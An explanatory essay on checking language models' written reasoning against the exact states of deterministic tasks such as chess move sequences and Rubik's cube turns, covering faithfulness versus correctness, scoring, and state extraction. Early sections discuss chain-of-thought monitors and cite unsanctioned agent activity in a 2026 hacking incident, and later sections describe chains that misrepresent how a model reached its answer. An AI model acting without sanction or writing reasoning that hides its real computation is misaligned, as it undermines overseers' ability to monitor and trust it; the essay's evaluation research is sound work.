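# Checking a language model's written reasoning against the exact states of a deterministic task

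## What can be checked when every step has one right result

A chain of thought, or *chain*, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Research papers also call chains *traces*. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. The model can therefore use an intermediate result it has written down, much as someone adding on paper uses a carried digit. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that models write chains mainly because this improves their performance. People and other programs can also read the chains.

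When a model gets a sum wrong, its developer reads the chain of thought to look for the line with the mistake. A user who cannot check an answer may trust it more if the working looks sound. AI companies also run monitors, which are programs that scan chains for signs of unauthorised behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count such monitoring among the most valuable ways to oversee advanced systems. They cite OpenAI's statement that its monitor would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity in the 2026 Hugging Face hacking incident if it had been running.

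All of this treats the chain as evidence, but the usual training gives only weak grounds for doing so. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded outputs, and they reward right answers. A chain with a false line therefore gets the same reward as a sound one if both reach the right answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the reward for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero covered the correctness and format of the answer but not the content of the chain.

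Readers cannot always see a model's full chain of thought. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models expose only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, or add coherence that the original lacked. Checking a summary therefore does not establish whether the original chain was correct.

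### Tasks with one state after every move

Reasoning in ordinary prose is hard to grade. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge analyses of possible security holes in computer code, giving them the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by the model DeepSeek-14B, the judges' joint verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case every judge wrongly accepted the claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory, although the functions involved all stop reading at the same null character. Even two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

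A school arithmetic word problem has no unique list of intermediate states. To find the cost of three pens and two notebooks, a solver can correctly start with the pens, start with the notebooks, or do everything in one line. Puduppully and colleagues worked with iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems whose generator records which quantity depends on which. Even there, the order of the steps need not be unique. Their program tests whether each step uses the recorded inputs and whether the arithmetic is right. It doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a chain can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

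Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Semantics* that there is no established ground truth for correct reasoning in mathematical prose without a record of exact states. Graders rely on their own reading or on other, unverified language models. Essays are even harder to check, because two good essays on the same question may share no intermediate steps.

A *deterministic task* removes this freedom: the starting state and the list of moves fix every later state. The *state* is everything about the position that can affect later moves or the required answer. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $m_t$ for the move at step $t$, and $s_t$ for the state after that move. The update rule is

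$$s_t = T(s_{t-1}, m_t)$$

where $T$ stands for the rules of the task. One state and one legal move go in, and exactly one state comes out. Applying $T$ to $s_0$ and $m_1$ gives $s_1$, applying it to $s_1$ and $m_2$ gives $s_2$, and so on down the list. The route by which a state came about makes no difference, because anything from the past that still matters is by definition part of the state.

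A program that implements $T$ can therefore compute every state without reading the model's text. A *written state* is a state that the model writes in its chain as the result of a given move. An *exact checker* is a program that computes the true state from the rules and compares the written state with it.

Every step has one right result when a model tracks a bank balance through a list of deposits and withdrawals, or the variables of a simple computer program as it runs. Chess has become a common choice for this kind of task. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues proposed it in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) because the exact state of the game is known at every point. In Walker and Lyons's benchmark, from *Chess-World-Model* (2026), the model has to track the game rather than play it.

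Applying a given chess move has one right result, but choosing a good move does not, at least not in the same sense. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked reasoning chains about the best move in a position by comparing the model's estimates of who was winning with those of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Stockfish's estimates are very good, but the rules of chess alone do not determine them.

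### Three plies of chess

A *ply* is one move by one side, so White's first move and Black's reply make two plies. Chess players usually number the pair as a single move, so counting in plies avoids ambiguity.

A *UCI move* is a chess move written as its start and end squares. The letter of a square gives its column (a to h, from White's left) and the number gives its row (1 to 8, from White's side), so g1f3 moves whatever stands on g1 to f3. The format is part of the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol designed by Rudolf Huber and Stefan Meyer-Kahlen that chess programs use to exchange commands. In Meyer-Kahlen's specification, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, castling is written as the king's move alone (e1g1 for White's short castling), and a promotion adds a letter for the new piece (e7e8q). The notation does not name the piece that moves, so a model that has lost track of the board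 state cannot tell from the characters g1f3 that a knight stands on g1.

*FEN*, short for Forsyth-Edwards Notation, puts a whole position on one line. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Forsyth-Edwards Notation* traces it to David Forsyth, a Scot who devised the system in the 19th century, and to Steven Edwards, who specified it for computers. The plies e2e4, e7e5 and g1f3 produce these states:

| Ply | UCI move | FEN after the move |
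|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1` |
| 1 | e2e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` |
| 2 | e7e5 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2` |
| 3 | g1f3 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

Each line has six fields separated by spaces. The longest field lists the rows from the eighth down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. In the last line, `5N2` means five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares, which puts the knight on f3.

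Next comes the side to move, `w` or `b`. The letters `KQkq` mean that both players still have the right to castle kingside and queenside. The fourth field gives the en passant square, which a pawn has just passed over in a two-square advance and where an enemy pawn might capture it. The table gives this square after every such advance. Some programs give it only when a capture is possible, so a checker needs one fixed convention before it can count errors.

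The last two fields are counters. The *PGN Reference*, the standard that includes FEN, defines the halfmove clock as the number of plies since the last pawn move or capture. This clock is at 1 after the knight's move. The fullmove number increases by one after each Black move.

FEN leaves out earlier positions, so it is not enough to decide whether a player may claim a draw because a position has occurred three times, as ChessBase's *FEN Format* explains. The state must include more than the FEN if a task involves such draws.

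### Correctness, agreement and dependence

Suppose a prompt gives the starting position and these three plies, and asks where the white knight from g1 now stands. The model writes a FEN after each ply and then submits a square. We can ask whether the written states are correct, whether the last one agrees with the submitted answer (that is, implies it), and whether the answer depended on the written states, so that different states would have led to a different answer. Published work often merges these questions, but answering yes to one does not answer the others.

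A model can reproduce the table exactly in its chain and then submit g1, which does not agree with the states it wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error. The researchers gave models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether town A is larger than town B and whether town B is larger than town A. Sometimes a model repeated the same reasoning for both but failed to reverse its yes or no. This happened in 84.4% of the 45 pairs labelled by hand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 3.4% of 29 pairs for DeepSeek R1. These figures are not rates for answers in general, because the researchers had picked pairs that already had something wrong with them.

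If the last FEN contains `7N` instead of `5N2` and the model answers h3, the chain and the answer agree, but both are wrong. If the prompt had asked only whose turn it is, the same incorrect board would have accompanied a correct answer, Black.

An answer that depends on the written state can still be wrong. A model that copies the knight's square from its last written state depends on that state completely, so it will submit h3 whenever it has written h3, even if the knight is on another square. The answer can also differ from the state it depends on. A model that always misreads the column by one would submit g3 after writing f3, and f3 after writing e3.

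A reader is most likely to be fooled when the written states are correct and the answer agrees with them but doesn't depend on them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this case in small models trained on arithmetic modulo 97, in which only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write 18 − 19 and then 96, because −1 and 96 are the same number in this arithmetic. In stepwise reasoning, the model computes the last number from the written line 18 − 19 alone. In skip-step reasoning, it ignores that line and computes the number from the original 2 × 9 − 19. Both kinds of model can print the same text. If the 18 is changed to 20 before the model answers, the stepwise model gives 1, while the skip-step model still gives 96.

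*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same contrast as two routes, one from the prompt through the chain to the answer and the other straight from the prompt to the answer. For three plies of chess the direct route is short, and a capable model could answer f3 without a chain. Models are also becoming able to complete longer tasks this way. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete without any chain "is greatly expanded". As that set grows, a flawless chain becomes weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

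### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use the word *faithful* in connection with all of these questions, which goes some way to explain the confusion between them.

"Faithful" sometimes means true to the task. Under one of the definitions in Wang and colleagues, a chain is faithful when its written step and its answer both match the ground truth. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026), a benchmark about the behaviour of simple physical devices, has a task named "trace faithfulness". The model must count the steps in a derivation that start from the wrong set of possibilities or do not follow from the law they cite. Because a program generated the derivations, "faithfulness" here can only mean following the rules, not reflecting a model's private computation.

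"Faithful" can also mean true to the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning not to confuse faithfulness in this sense with a correct argument for solving the task.

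On some chains, the two meanings lead to opposite verdicts. The skip-step model's chain is arithmetically correct but misrepresents how the model got its number. A model that writes h3 for the knight, and submits h3 because it wrote h3, is wrong about chess but has accurately recorded that step. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tells its judges to count a flawed but genuine chain as faithful. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires both properties, calling a process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the final answer. Calling a chain unfaithful under this definition doesn't show whether it is incorrect, not causally coupled to the answer, or both.

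From here on, we use *faithful* only for a chain that reflects how the model reached its answer, and *correct* for one whose states match the rules.

A correctness check covers only the written text, not the computation that produced it. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model may write a wrong state because of a formatting slip or noise in generation, so the error does not prove that the model failed to track the position. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y for the bananas left in a basket and then, without comment, y = 2 × 70 = 140. The first equation was wrong, but the calculation that followed did not use it.

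Faithfulness is much harder to establish. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and researchers rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Faithfulness also requires more than the answer depending on the written steps. Editing a step may change the answer even if the chain omits something else that influenced the model, such as a hint in the prompt.

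An exact checker is enough to determine whether the written states are correct and whether the last one matches the submitted answer. Testing whether the answer depended on those states requires changing the written steps and seeing what the model then submits.

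## Choosing the task and defining the complete state

Before running any model, the evaluator has to specify the starting state, the notation for the moves, the rules, what the state contains, and when two states count as equal. If any of these definitions is incomplete, the checker can reject a correct state or accept a wrong one.

A chess test can start from the normal opening position or from a FEN taken from the middle of a game. Models know the opening position well, but they have to read a mid-game FEN before they can update it, and some models read FEN badly. In *ChessQA*, a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts. All of this information was already in the FEN, yet accuracy across the benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that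 gives the wrong state after one ply may therefore have misread the starting position rather than misapplied the move.

The main alternative to UCI for writing moves is standard algebraic notation (SAN), which chess books use. SAN writes g1f3 as Nf3. It names the piece but usually leaves out the starting square, so the reader needs the position to work out which knight can reach f3. Wen and colleagues chose UCI because it gives each move only one spelling, while SAN adds letters when two pieces could reach the same square and symbols for check and mate. The choice also affects the difficulty, because a model that has lost track of the board can still read the piece from SAN but not from UCI.

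UCI also omits the type of piece captured. A program playing the moves forwards can get this from the previous state, but in retrograde analysis the solver has to work out how the position came about. One problem in *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) has two possible last moves: a pawn on b7 captures either a rook or a knight on c8 and promotes to a rook. Both moves are written b7c8r in UCI, so a checker that compared only UCI strings would treat them as the same answer. *RetroChessBench* also compares the type of piece captured.

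The rules must specify when the game ends. In ordinary chess, a player who may claim a draw can also play on. Walker and Lyons end their randomly generated games as soon as a draw can be claimed. Either choice works as long as the program that generates the move lists and the program that checks the states use the same rule.

### Why a picture of the board is not enough

From the opening position, play these eight plies:

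`g1f3 g8f6 h1g1 f6g8 g1h1 g8f6 f3g1 f6g8`

White brings out a knight, moves the rook one square to the left and back again, and then returns the knight. Black moves a knight out and back twice. All 32 pieces now stand where they started, and a photograph of the board would look the same as one taken before the game. The FENs differ:

| Position | FEN |
|---|---|
| Before the first ply | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1` |
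| After the eighth ply | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w Qkq - 8 5` |

The important difference is the missing `K`. The third ply, h1g1, ended White's right to castle kingside, because a king cannot castle with a rook that has moved, even if the rook later returns to its original square. The counters have also changed, because the players have made eight plies without a pawn move or a capture and White's fifth move comes next.

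A checker that compared only the pieces would pass a model that wrote `KQkq` here. The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, until White's bishop and knight had left f1 and g1 and somebody asked the model for White's legal moves. The model would then probably include e1g1.

A model can also delete a castling right too early. In the opening position, neither side can castle yet because other pieces stand between the kings and the rooks, but the castling field is still `KQkq`.

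Which FEN fields the state must include depends on the question. If the evaluator provides a sequence of legal moves and asks only where one knight ends up, the state can omit castling rights and the move counters. If the evaluator asks for all legal moves, the state needs castling rights but not the fullmove number. If the evaluator asks for a complete FEN, the state must include all six fields, even those that affect nothing else in the test.

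### When different strings describe the same state

Some programs fill in the en passant field only when a capture is possible. Of these, some require only an enemy pawn beside the pawn that has just moved, while others require the capture to be legal. The results can differ because a capture may be illegal if it exposes the capturing player's own king. The table compares these two conventions with a third, which fills in the field after every two-square pawn advance.

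| Last move and position | After every advance | Enemy pawn alongside | Capture legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2e4 from the opening position | `e3` | `-` | `-` |
| e2e4, with a black pawn on d4 shielding its king on d8 from a white rook on d1 | `e3` | `e3` | `-` |
| d7d5, with a white pawn on e5 that is free to capture | `d6` | `d6` | `d6` |

In the middle row, capturing on e3 would take the black pawn off the d-file and expose the king to the rook. In the first two rows, the legal moves are therefore the same with `e3` as with `-`, but a program that compares the strings will still mark one of them wrong.

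Walker and Lyons record an en passant square only when the capture is legal. Wen and colleagues ask for "the exact resulting FEN" and compare the model's last line with the stored answer character by character. Their prompt gives the opening position as an example of the format, but this doesn't show when to fill in the en passant field. A model that follows a different convention from the answer key can then be marked wrong whenever the last move is a two-square pawn advance. A checker that compares the position after every ply can hit this mismatch after every such advance, so it would report far more false errors.

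Telling the model the convention helps, but a comparison that doesn't depend on the convention is safer. The checker can load both FENs into a chess program, test whether each position allows a legal en passant capture, and compare the results. Ignoring the field altogether would miss real errors. After e2e4, a7a6, e4e5 and d7d5, for example, White can capture en passant on d6, so a model that writes `-` has left out a legal move.

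### Three scores for the same state

*Exact match* gives one point if every part of the written state is right and zero otherwise. It is the only one of the three scores here that detects every error in the chosen state, but it gives the same zero to a halfmove clock that is off by one and a board with the pieces in random places.

The *share of squares right* gives credit for a nearly correct board, but in chess it gives too much. An ordinary move changes two squares, an en passant capture three, and castling four. A model that starts from a correct board and ignores the next move will still have at least 60 of the 64 squares right, and usually 62, or 97%. The score also leaves out the side to move, the castling rights and everything else that isn't on a square.

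In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Romain Harang and colleagues proposed a third score, which compares the moves allowed by the written state with those allowed by the true state. One of their arguments for it is that a written board missing only a king has more than 98% of its squares right but is not a valid chess position.

Let $s$ be the true state, $\hat{s}$ the written one, and $A_m(s)$ the set of all legal sequences of $m$ plies from $s$. A program generates a sequence $a$ by choosing one legal move at random, applying it, choosing the next, and so on. The two parts of the score are

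$$p_m = \Pr_{a \text{ from } \hat{s}}\left[a \in A_m(s)\right], \qquad r_m = \Pr_{a \text{ from } s}\left[a \in A_m(\hat{s})\right].$$

The precision $p_m$ is the probability that a sequence generated from the written state is also legal in the true state. It falls when the written state allows moves that the true state doesn't. The recall $r_m$ is the probability that a sequence generated from the true state is also legal in the written state, so it falls when the written state rules out legal moves.

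The table gives all three scores for five faulty versions of the state after the eight plies above. The last two columns use a lookahead of one ply ($m = 1$).

| Error in the written state | Exact match | Squares right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `KQkq` instead of `Qkq` | fails | 64 of 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfmove clock 7 instead of 8 | fails | 64 of 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Black to move instead of White | fails | 64 of 64 | 0 | 0 |
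| White pawn missing from a2 | fails | 63 of 64 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| White queen missing from d1 | fails | 63 of 64 | 0.95 | 1 |

Legal-move overlap is good at detecting the wrong side to move, which the count of squares misses, but bad at detecting a missing queen. The queen is boxed in and has no legal moves, so removing it only lets the king move to d1, which gives 21 legal moves instead of 20. The missing pawn removes two of White's pawn moves and gives the rook on a1 six moves that it should not have.

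Looking further ahead catches more errors, but some appear only beyond the depth tested. Harang and colleagues used four plies in their main experiment, and the false castling right in the first row gets a perfect score at that depth. White must move a pawn, the bishop and the knight before castling, so it could castle on the seventh ply at the earliest. Even at seven plies, only about one random sequence in several thousand would include the illegal castling move. Recall would not fall at any depth, because an extra right doesn't remove any legal moves.

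Greater depth also requires more samples. If 80% of the sequences remain legal at each ply, 41% survive four plies but only about 1% survive twenty, and measuring such a small share takes many sequences. *Tracking World States with Language Models* reduces the number needed by estimating the chance of survival at each ply separately and multiplying the results. If this chance is the same at every ply, the number of samples grows with the square of the depth instead of exponentially.

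The researchers tried the score on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. They took 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess, cut each off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked the model to turn each list of moves into a FEN. Average four-ply precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest lists to 0.015 for the longest. Across all games, precision ranked the answers much as *edit distance* did, which is the number of character edits needed to correct the FEN (the rank correlation was 0.69). The two scores agreed less within the groups of longer games, where GPT-4o did worst, so the choice of score mattered most for those games.

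An evaluator can report all three, but I would judge correctness by exact match on a normalised state and use the other two to describe the errors.

### Scores for language models

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and tested whether the models predicted legal moves. According to Pricope's summary of their results, including explicit information about the state helped when there was little training data. In later benchmarks, models must write the state itself.

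Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark, published as a blog post in May 2025, tests whether a model can produce the final FEN of a chess game from its moves in SAN. Wen and colleagues list its main measures as exact FEN match and a legality check. They say it shows that models fail to keep the position legal and to reconstruct it over long move lists.

ChessQA has three state-tracking tasks with 100 questions each. The model gets a FEN and has to apply 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 UCI moves, depending on the task. The positions come from broadcast games, after the first 30 plies, so a model can't rely on knowing the openings. The model can reason at any length within a token limit and must put the resulting FEN on the last line. ChessQA checks that final state exactly and ignores any intermediate states the model wrote.

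GPT-5 with reasoning switched on scored 97% in ChessQA's "structural" category in October 2025. Only three of the category's 11 tasks test state tracking. The other eight involve things like listing a piece's legal moves or identifying the pieces giving check. A score of 97% means 33 errors in 1,100 questions, so GPT-5 got between 89% and 100% of the 300 state-tracking questions right, depending on how many of the errors were among them. It was therefore already good at applying up to 15 moves, although the 97% doesn't show whether it did worse on the longer lists of moves.

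GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the most recent chess results are for retrograde problems, which require a search for a hidden history. Pricope tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 of these problems in October 2026, twice each. It failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope selected most of the problems partly because the model had failed on them, and state tracking only requires applying moves that are given, so the results don't imply that GPT-6 Astra would struggle to apply 15 moves to a FEN.

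### Human games and random games

Chess-World-Model, the benchmark by Walker and Lyons, checks states much more thoroughly. It requires a complete state at the starting position and after every ply, and splits each state into 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for the side to move, four for the castling rights, two for the en passant square and four for the two counters. Like FEN, these labels do not include earlier positions.

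Walker and Lyons trained small models for this one task on 10 million Lichess games, rather than testing chatbots. The models output the labels without writing any reasoning. The largest had between 35 and 43 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One was a Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The other three, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, are recurrent models, which update a running summary with each move. The results are more useful for designing a test than for predicting how well a large language model would do on it.

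Each model was tested on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The random games averaged 328 plies and the human games 69, so Walker and Lyons also cut the random games to the lengths of the human games. The table gives percentages for the largest models. The first three columns of results show exact matches on all 75 labels, and the last two break down the results for the full-length random games.

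| Model | Human games | Random, same lengths | Random, full length | Full length, ignoring counters | Full length, share of labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96 | 97.38 | 72.93 | 81.10 | 99.33 |
| SLiCE | 99.95 | 96.60 | 73.46 | 84.64 | 99.49 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99 | 99.03 | 81.13 | 92.01 | 99.66 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96 | 98.71 | 61.19 | 87.43 | 99.22 |

All four models look equally good and close to perfect on human games. But the Transformer's error rate rises from 0.04% to 2.62% on random games of the same length, played under the same rules.

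Human chess games contain many regularities that a model can use in place of the rules. For example, the move e1g1 is nearly always White castling in human games, so a model can learn to move a rook from h1 to f1 whenever it sees e1g1. In random play, the piece on e1 may well be a rook or a queen, in which case the move leaves h1 and f1 unchanged and the shortcut gives the wrong position. To get both cases right, a model has to track which piece is on e1.

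Walker and Lyons could rule out two simpler explanations. Every move string in the random games also appeared in the training data. In the human test games, 17% of the opening sequences also appeared in training, but the largest models still had at least 99.93% exact matches when these were removed. The models hadn't just memorised those games, though they may still have relied on more general habits of human play, such as where pieces usually stand.

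The last column shows again that a model can get most labels right and still get many states wrong. Gated DeltaNet got 99.22% of the labels right but made a mistake in almost four out of ten states. Between plies 500 and 520, Mamba-3 got 97% of the labels right but no state completely right.

The definition of the state also changed the ranking. On the full-length random games, Gated DeltaNet came last when the score included the counters and second when it did not. It got both counters right in only 66% of states. The appropriate ranking therefore depends on whether someone needs a complete FEN or only the legal moves.

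For a test of written reasoning, I would include both human and random games, cut to the same lengths. Random play is not a complete solution, and Walker and Lyons note that tests aimed at castling, en passant and promotion may reveal other weaknesses. The eight-ply rook manoeuvre is one such test, and more are easy to write by hand.

### Rubik's cube as an alternative

Each turn of a Rubik's cube also has exactly one result. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the state of the standard cube as 54 letters, one for the colour of each sticker. There are about 4.3 × 10^19 possible states. The string fully specifies the state once the evaluator has fixed the order of the stickers and the way the cube is held. The evaluator doesn't need to record past moves, as with castling rights in chess, because two cubes that look the same on all sides behave the same.

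A picture can still be incomplete because it doesn't show the back of the cube. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026), which uses the smaller 2×2×2 cube, a fixed camera shows 12 of the 24 stickers. The notation also has to define what counts as one move. Gao and colleagues allow 12 moves, all quarter turns, while *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) counts half turns as single moves and so has 18. A half turn is two moves in the first system and one in the second, which changes how many states the model should write.

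A quarter turn of a Rubik's Cube moves 20 of the 54 stickers, so a model that ignores a move usually loses far more credit than it would in chess. Partial credit is still misleading, though. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) asked models to read the front face of a cube from an image. After three scrambling moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.8% of the stickers right but only 84.0% of the complete faces, even though each face has just nine stickers. Legal-move overlap is useless for the cube because every face can turn in every state, so even a completely wrong state would get a perfect score.

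The main advantage of chess is that models can already write its notation. Wen and colleagues note that FEN and UCI are so common online that models have almost certainly seen them in training. A 54-letter cube string has no such standard form, so the evaluator has to explain the order of the letters. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both illegal notation and false claims about the state among models' failures on the cube, and a checker has to distinguish the two. On the other hand, models have presumably seen far fewer cube scrambles than chess openings, which leaves less room for the shortcuts that human games allow.

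## Turning written reasoning into states a program can compare

An exact checker needs states to compare, and models rarely write their reasoning as a clean list of positions. For the three plies e2e4, e7e5 and g1f3, a model might write:

> White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to e5. Then g1f3 puts the knight on h3. No, f3. So we have `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq -`.

This chain contains no complete state after ply 1 or ply 2. It includes a wrong square that is later withdrawn, and its FEN has only four of the six fields. Before a program can check the chain, the evaluator has to decide which statements in it count as claims about the board and after which ply each claim is meant to hold. There are three ways to do this: require the model to write its states in a fixed format, write rules that find states in free text, or have a second model read the chain.

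### Requiring a fixed format

For short lists of moves, a fixed format is the best place to start. The evaluator can tell the model to write one line per move, with the ply number, the UCI move and the full FEN. A short program can then read every line, and a missing line is easy to spot. Valmeekam and colleagues could check their models' maze-solving reasoning with a program because they had trained the models to write in a fixed notation.

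A program that reads only the required lines misses everything else the model writes. The chess model in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) writes a paragraph of explanation followed by labelled fields for its best move and the expected continuation. A chess engine checked the moves, and another language model graded the prose. On 1,000 positions from human games, the recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the prose scored only 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts. Correct fields are therefore weak evidence that the text around them is correct.

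The required format may also miss much of the reasoning, because many models now reason at length before they write a response and may use the format only in the response. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering problems in which a program computes every intermediate value. They asked for numbered steps and checked the response, but not the reasoning that some models return separately. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the median output was 3,060 tokens and the median amount of separate reasoning was 2,380, so most of what the model wrote was not checked.

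A required format can change the reasoning itself. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) warn in *interwhen* that forcing a model to work in fixed steps can constrain its strategy. In chess, writing a full FEN after each ply may help the model by giving it an up-to-date board to read from. But it also makes the model copy all 64 squares each time, even if the question concerns only one knight, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

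Comparing final answers may not reveal such a change. When Gull and colleagues added the relevant equations to their prompts, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by no more than five percentage points, but both models wrote out more of the intermediate values. An evaluator should run the same move lists with and without the format, then compare the answers, the chain lengths and any states it can read from both. If these differ, the score applies only to the model working in that format.

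### Finding states with rules

A program can also search free text for patterns. A FEN is easy to recognise because its first field has eight groups of characters separated by slashes. Pattern matching gives the same result every time, and it can't silently correct a model's mistake. But it can miss wording the programmer didn't expect. For example, a pattern for "knight on f3" misses "the knight lands on f3".

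Rules can also match the right characters where they mean something else. One of the checks in *ENGTRACE* looks for each intermediate value anywhere in the response, whatever the number refers to. To measure how often this produced accidental matches, Gull and colleagues checked wrong answers against the values from a different version of the same problem. Depending on the model, up to 17.5% of those values still appeared in the wrong answers. Written reasoning about chess has the same problem, since "f3" can be a knight's square, a threat or a move the model considered and rejected.

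A comparison can also fail when equivalent answers are written differently. The final-answer check gave only partial credit to a response with $\cos(\pi n/8)$ where the reference had $\cos(15\pi n/8)$, although the two are equal for every whole number $n$. For chess, normalising the FENs before comparing them removes most errors of this kind.

### Using a second model as a reader

A language model used to extract states handles varied wording much better, but it can invent states. Its most damaging mistake is to silently correct an error in the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning puts the knight on h3 after the move g1f3, but the extracting model follows the move and returns a board with the knight on f3. The checker then passes a state that the model being checked never wrote. An extracting model that is good at chess may be especially prone to this.

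The evaluator should use an *extractor* to report which state the model wrote after a given ply, such as ply 3, and a separate *judge* to decide whether that state is right. The extractor should see neither the true states nor the answer key. It is also safer to withhold the starting position and the original move list, because a capable extractor can work out the true states from them. It can usually identify the written state from the moves and ply numbers in the model's reasoning.

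The extractor can also be required to quote the exact words that support each state. A program can then search the written reasoning for each quote and reject any state whose quote doesn't appear there. This catches invented quotes, but the extractor can still misread a real one.

#### VeryTrace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, translate a whole chain into a small formal language that a program can run:

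1. A model solves the problem in numbered steps, listing the premises, the calculation and any variables that change.
2. A context extractor reads only the problem. It lists the starting facts, assumptions, initial values and constraints, such as cells that a robot must not enter. Because it does not see the chain, it can't leave out a constraint to make a faulty chain look valid.
3. A translator reads the problem, this list and the chain, and rewrites the chain in the formal language. Each calculation becomes an executable expression together with the result that the chain claims. Each inference names the facts or earlier steps it relies on.
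4. A program checks the references between steps, reruns the calculations and tests every constraint that the translator could express as code. A language model judges the other constraints, the verbal inferences and the conclusion.
5. If a check fails, the first model receives the error report and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The separation in step 2 is incomplete because the translator's instructions are to add any further assumptions and constraints it finds in the chain. A false assumption can therefore still get in, and the judging model has to catch it.

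Zhong and colleagues compared this design with a single translator that extracts the context and formalises the chain in one step. The two-stage version solved 27 of 30 competition mathematics problems, against 26 for the single translator. It succeeded on 94.7% of robot planning tasks, against 88.4%, but did slightly worse on questions about family relationships, with 69.3% against 70.7%. Only the planning result gives much support for separating the two steps. All these success rates were recorded after the model had a chance to repair its work, so they do not measure the translator's accuracy.

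Zhong and colleagues had a model rate the translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the system judged the reasoning correctly and 7.55 when it judged incorrectly. Without human labels, we can't tell from these ratings how often the translator changed the meaning of a step. In a separate test on school mathematics, the complete system accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

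In a deterministic task, the evaluator already has the starting state and the rules in a form a program can use, so a language model only has to read the states from the written reasoning.

#### interwhen

The system of Bhat and colleagues reads the chain while the model is still writing it:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the written rules of the task into code. It can also produce machine-checked proofs that the code matches a formal version of the rules.
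2. During the run, the system pauses for a reading at regular intervals. In the puzzle tasks it does so after every 40 double line breaks. It starts a copy of the same model on the chain so far and asks the copy to list the states, such as the moves made in a maze. The original run continues and never sees this request.
3. The code checks the extracted states and returns true, false or unknown. It returns unknown if the chain does not yet contain the values it needs.
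4. If the result is false, the system discards everything the model wrote after the copying point, inserts an error message and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections it returns "No solution".

Extracting states from the written reasoning lets the model reason without a fixed format. Extraction errors affected only 0.04% of the maze states. That is encouraging, but a maze move is much simpler to read than a chess position with 64 squares, castling rights and counters.

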